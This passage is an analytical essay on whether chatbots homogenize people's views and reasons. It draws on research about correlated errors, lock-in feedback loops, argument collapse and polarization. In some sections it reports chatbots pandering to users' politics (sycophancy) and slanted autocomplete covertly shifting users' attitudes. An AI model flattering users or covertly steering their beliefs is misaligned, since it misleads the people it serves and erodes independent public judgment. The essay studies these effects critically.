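The people in Tessler and colleagues' groups knew they were looking for common ground. People who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage on their own aren't trying to agree with anyone, but millions of them may be getting the same few arguments from the same few models. Homogenization is a loss of variety in a population's conclusions or reasons caused by many people drawing on the same source.

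Homogenization is easy to confuse with a net shift. If everyone becomes ten points more favourable to a wage rise, the average moves by ten points, but people differ from one another as much as before. Depolarization is any narrowing of the spread of stances or the gap between the parties, whatever the cause. Homogenization can produce it, but so can a public debate in which everyone hears something different. People may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Any accurate source would then have brought them to roughly the same view, whereas after homogenization their shared view depends on which source they happened to use.

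People can become more alike in some ways but not others. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples and phrasing among the things that may become more similar when people write with AI. Supporters and opponents of a wage rise could all start talking about "balancing living standards and business viability" and still vote on opposite sides. People could also reach the same conclusion for many different reasons.

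A source can narrow the range of reasons people consider without making any mistakes. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers its users. When they repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Similarly, a chatbot that always explained the minimum wage through restaurants could leave millions of people thinking only about restaurants, even if every explanation were accurate.

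### Two towns with the same opinion

Two hypothetical towns, Ashby and Millbrook, each have 1,000 voters, with the same mix of opinions at the start. In Ashby, people spend a month arguing about a $15 minimum wage in kitchens, workplaces and pubs. In Millbrook, everyone asks the same chatbot in private. In both towns, 70% end up favouring a gradual increase, the average forecast is one million lost jobs, and people's forecasts vary by the same amount.

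Ashby and Millbrook have the same net shift and the same spread of conclusions, so a researcher would have to ask people why they hold their views to find that the reasons are more alike in Millbrook. Most people there give the chatbot's three reasons. In Ashby, a café owner describes her own payroll, a nurse talks about patients who work two jobs, and somebody else trusts a cousin who is an accountant.

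If the chatbot's main argument rests on a study with a calculation error, most people in Millbrook lose the basis for their opinion at once, while Ashby loses only the few who relied on that study. Ashby's agreement is also some evidence that its view is right, because people with different experiences reached it separately, whereas people in Millbrook are mostly repeating what the chatbot said.

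Real cases are less clear. Everyone in Ashby might read the same newspaper, and Millbrook's chatbot might have passed on the CBO's estimates accurately. One test would be to give half of Millbrook a different source. If that half still reached the same view, shared evidence would be the more likely explanation. A second chatbot might not be different enough, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between six models' effects on people's views.

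### Small errors that everyone shares

When many people estimate something, errors in different directions cancel out in the average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that this depends on independence, because if many people consult the same few models, they may all err in the same direction, and those errors accumulate instead.

Let *n* people each make a judgment whose error has standard deviation *s*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. Adding up everyone's variance and the covariance of every pair gives

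variance of the average = (1/*n*²) × [*n* × *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*²] = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As the group grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *r* does not change. The table shows the results when 1,000 people make a judgment on a scale from 0 to 100 and *s* is 20.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent judgments | Typical spread among the 1,000 people |
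|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 91 | 19.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 0.20 | 9.0 | 5 | 17.9 |

A correlation of 0.05 makes the average about seven times less precise. Such a correlation would arise if a common source pushed everyone the same way, typically by 4.5 points, in a direction nobody knew beforehand. People wouldn't notice the push in themselves, because their own errors would be much larger. A survey probably wouldn't detect it either, because the spread among people falls only from 20 to 19.5. Adding more people would hardly improve precision, since even with a million the standard deviation of the average would be about 4.5.

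The equivalent number of independent judgments comes from the same formula that Ortoleva and Snowberg apply to one person's experiences. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the formula for voters and shows that the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*. It also shows that if a common influence never makes voters more likely to be wrong than right on a yes-or-no question, the majority in a large enough group will still be right despite shared errors. But any influence that pushes everyone's forecasts of job losses in the same direction also shifts the average forecast.

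A chatbot might also make each person more accurate. If it halved everyone's error to 10 but raised the correlation from 0 to 0.05, the standard deviation of the average would still rise from 0.6 to 2.3. But people's errors are already correlated without chatbots, because people share newspapers, parties and teachers. If the correlation was already 0.05 and the chatbot left it there, halving everyone's error would also halve the error of the average. The accuracy of the average therefore also depends on whether chatbots make people's errors more alike than the sources they replace do.

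Copies of a single model make very similar errors. In the simulated betting markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. People who consult a model also have their own knowledge and other sources, so their errors should be much less correlated than the copies' errors.

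Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider a similar worry about employers who all screen applicants with one algorithm. They doubt that this makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same people, but they accept that it wastes the wisdom of crowds. They also argue that a single algorithm tends to favour candidates about whom there is less uncertainty. A chatbot might likewise be biased against unfamiliar policies, such as a different minimum wage for each region, if few people have written about them.

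### When models learn from their users

Shared errors could grow if models learn from the people they influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs. For example, a user tells a chatbot that they fear heavy job losses. The developer trains the next version on conversations like this one, and the new version tells the user that heavy losses are likely. The user takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly echoes what users said earlier, and speaks with more certainty next time.

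Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI. At every step, each person gets a new and unbiased, though imprecise, piece of evidence about some quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Beliefs settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ ≤ 1

If the product is greater than 1, everyone becomes confident of a false value, because the echoes build up faster than the evidence. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1. With a million people, it happens when both are just over 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition. The result also assumes that nobody allows for the echo. Users who realized that the AI had learned from them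 could give its agreement less weight.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' starting opinions were based on posts from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model also served as an authority that combined all the agents' opinions into one view and broadcast it to them, and the agents used it to update their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions that had varied widely ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

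A simulation like this shows what could happen under its assumptions, but not how likely it is. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show how much real users trust a chatbot. One model played every agent, which may have made agreement easier than it would be among people with different temperaments and interests. The agents also received no new outside evidence, while real people can see whether a local café lays off staff. Qiu and colleagues say that more realistic simulations should include such evidence, because a belief is locked in only if it persists despite that evidence.

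They also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over about a year, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

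Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. The measure also covers what people wrote about, not what they believed. If every user asked about abortion, their messages would contain very similar concepts even if their opinions differed widely.

### Do chatbots draw people to the centre?

Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis of March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, suggested that chatbots make people's conclusions more alike. It reported that all the chatbots tested nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate views closer to those of experts. Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. The analysis used tens of thousands of survey responses, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the Cooperative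 Election Study, a survey of Americans.

No real people took part in the conversations, however. In a critique that UnHerd (2026) published, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch points out that other language models played the users. Burn-Murdoch told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on the survey, and then calculated each one's final position as

new position = 0.8 × starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

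Much of the result follows from the formula itself. If one user starts at 90, another starts at 20 and the chatbot's answer is at 60, they finish at 84 and 28, and the gap between them falls from 70 points to 56. Any chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would shrink every gap by a fifth. A chatbot that leaned partly towards each user's view would shrink the gaps by less, but it would still shrink them unless its answers to two users were as far apart as their starting views. The analysis is therefore evidence about where chatbots' answers lie, but not about how far people move towards them.

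Rosen-Birch also objects that the study cited in support of the 20% weight tested chatbots that had been told to persuade people. This seems right, and ordinary chatbots may have much less influence, as Aldahoul and colleagues' later experiment suggests. Rosen-Birch's complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy is less convincing, because Burn-Murdoch reports that users with extreme views still moved towards the centre on average when the chatbots knew their politics.

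Experiments with real people have given mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings converged in 25 of 30 tasks, but only ten of these effects were at least marginally significant, and only one task asked about support for a policy. The two sides' guesses about what other participants would choose also moved closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations, so a chatbot may affect what people believe others think. People's views became slightly more spread out after Hewitt and colleagues' policy conversations. Li and colleagues' discussion groups converged after using a questioning chatbot, but so did groups that had only watched an irrelevant video.

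### The same arguments in the same words

There is better evidence that models narrow the range of arguments, although most of it comes from studying texts rather than people's beliefs. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five companies' models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

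One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended sensible hygiene without pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences and the futility of trying to control suburban life. Even when asked for a varied set of essays, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments.

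The human figure is probably higher than it would be for the general public, because the newspaper invited the writers and an editor has little reason to invite several people to say the same thing. Ordinary voters might repeat one another much more. Even so, the five models' similarity is striking and suggests that users would gain little variety by switching from one company's chatbot to another's.

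Users seem more likely to adopt a model's arguments when they leave more of the writing to it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 had the model generate a large part of the text. Their essays were similar in meaning, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. The rest of the 55 used the model mainly for information or advice, or not at all, and wrote essays much like those of people without access.

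People chose how much to use the model, so those with no strong opinion may simply have handed over more of the work. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its author had become neutral. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. AI can also make wording more uniform without changing the core content, as Sourati and colleagues found in an analysis of 880,000 texts described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

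Writing with AI can also change what people believe. In a Cornell University study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an autocomplete tool offered suggestions slanted towards one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. A fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the experiments had more than 2,500 participants and that warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

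Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using one biased model could sway a whole population. This net shift need not make views less varied, but averaging cannot remove it because people share the same push. The half-point push is about 12% of the length of a five-point scale, much larger than the 4.5 points out of 100 in the earlier example. The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, so an ordinary writing assistant may push less.

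Designers can also build a model to add variety. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. A bot compared each discussion with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. Three times, it asked whether the group had considered an argument missing from the discussion.

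In the first experiment, groups with the bot voiced an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups where the bot appeared as a moderator voiced 17.4, compared with 15.4. Participants did not feel that these discussions represented people's views better, and in the second experiment they mostly felt the opposite. The bot drew its suggestions for every group from the same list, so each discussion could have become broader while the discussions became more like one another.

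### Drifting apart instead

Chatbots that adapt to each user might drive users' views apart. If they pander to people's politics, supporters and opponents of a wage rise will get different answers. In Batista and Griffiths' model of sycophancy, a group splits into two camps, each certain of the opposite view.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using the same months a year earlier as a baseline. Liberal commenters' posts became more liberal and conservative commenters' posts more conservative. The shift was large enough to move the median commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. It was concentrated among people who commented less often, whose writing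 also showed more signs of AI assistance. Comments became less hostile and toxic over the same period.

Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to AI-assisted comments' tendency to echo the post they reply to. When people reply mostly to their own side, this echoing makes each side more extreme. It also makes comments within a discussion more alike, so each side could be growing more uniform while the sides move further apart.

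The study's researchers couldn't identify AI-assisted comments with certainty, so for this part of the analysis they classified the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. That cutoff isn't an estimate of how many people used ChatGPT in its first three months. They measured ideology by comparing each comment's phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Someone who starts writing "death tax" instead of "estate tax" will therefore look more conservative even if their opinion of the tax hasn't changed.

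Simulations suggest that the amount of personalization affects how a model shifts users' views. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew like-minded groups away from extreme views, while a model that adapted to the user's profile had the strongest influence overall. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization wouldn't prevent lock-in, because it would replace one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user.

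People's opinions can diverge while their reasons become more alike. If a chatbot gave every supporter of a minimum wage rise the same three reasons and every opponent a different three, the two sides might move further apart, but the hundreds of arguments a country once had about the policy would be reduced to six. A researcher who measured only the spread of opinions would see more variety and miss the loss of arguments.

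### How the fourth premise fares

Chatbots could plausibly avoid making people's conclusions more alike, but this is unproven. Experiments with ordinary chatbots have found small shifts both toward and away from agreement, and the strongest claims of convergence come from studies of simulated users. It is doubtful that chatbots can avoid making people's reasons more alike when they supply the arguments, because different companies' models supply much the same ones.

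A non-directive chatbot should preserve more variety in users' views, since users have to provide their own reasons. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who kept control of their writing also kept its variety. But a chatbot that asks questions can still direct users' attention to the same considerations. If it always asks what else a restaurant could do besides cutting staff, many users will form an opinion about restaurant prices. To test this, researchers could assign groups to use one chatbot, a mixture of chatbots or none, then ask people for their reasons and count how often two people in the same group give the same one.

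Designers could reduce the risk by giving different users different considerations. Suppose a chatbot's choice of questions produces a correlation of 0.05 between its users' errors. If the designers wrote five versions with unrelated slants and assigned them at random, two users would get the same version only a fifth of the time. The average correlation would fall to 0.01, and among 1,000 people the standard deviation of their average error would drop from 4.5 points to 2.1. The benefit would be smaller if all five versions ran on one model, because they would share any slant the model has.
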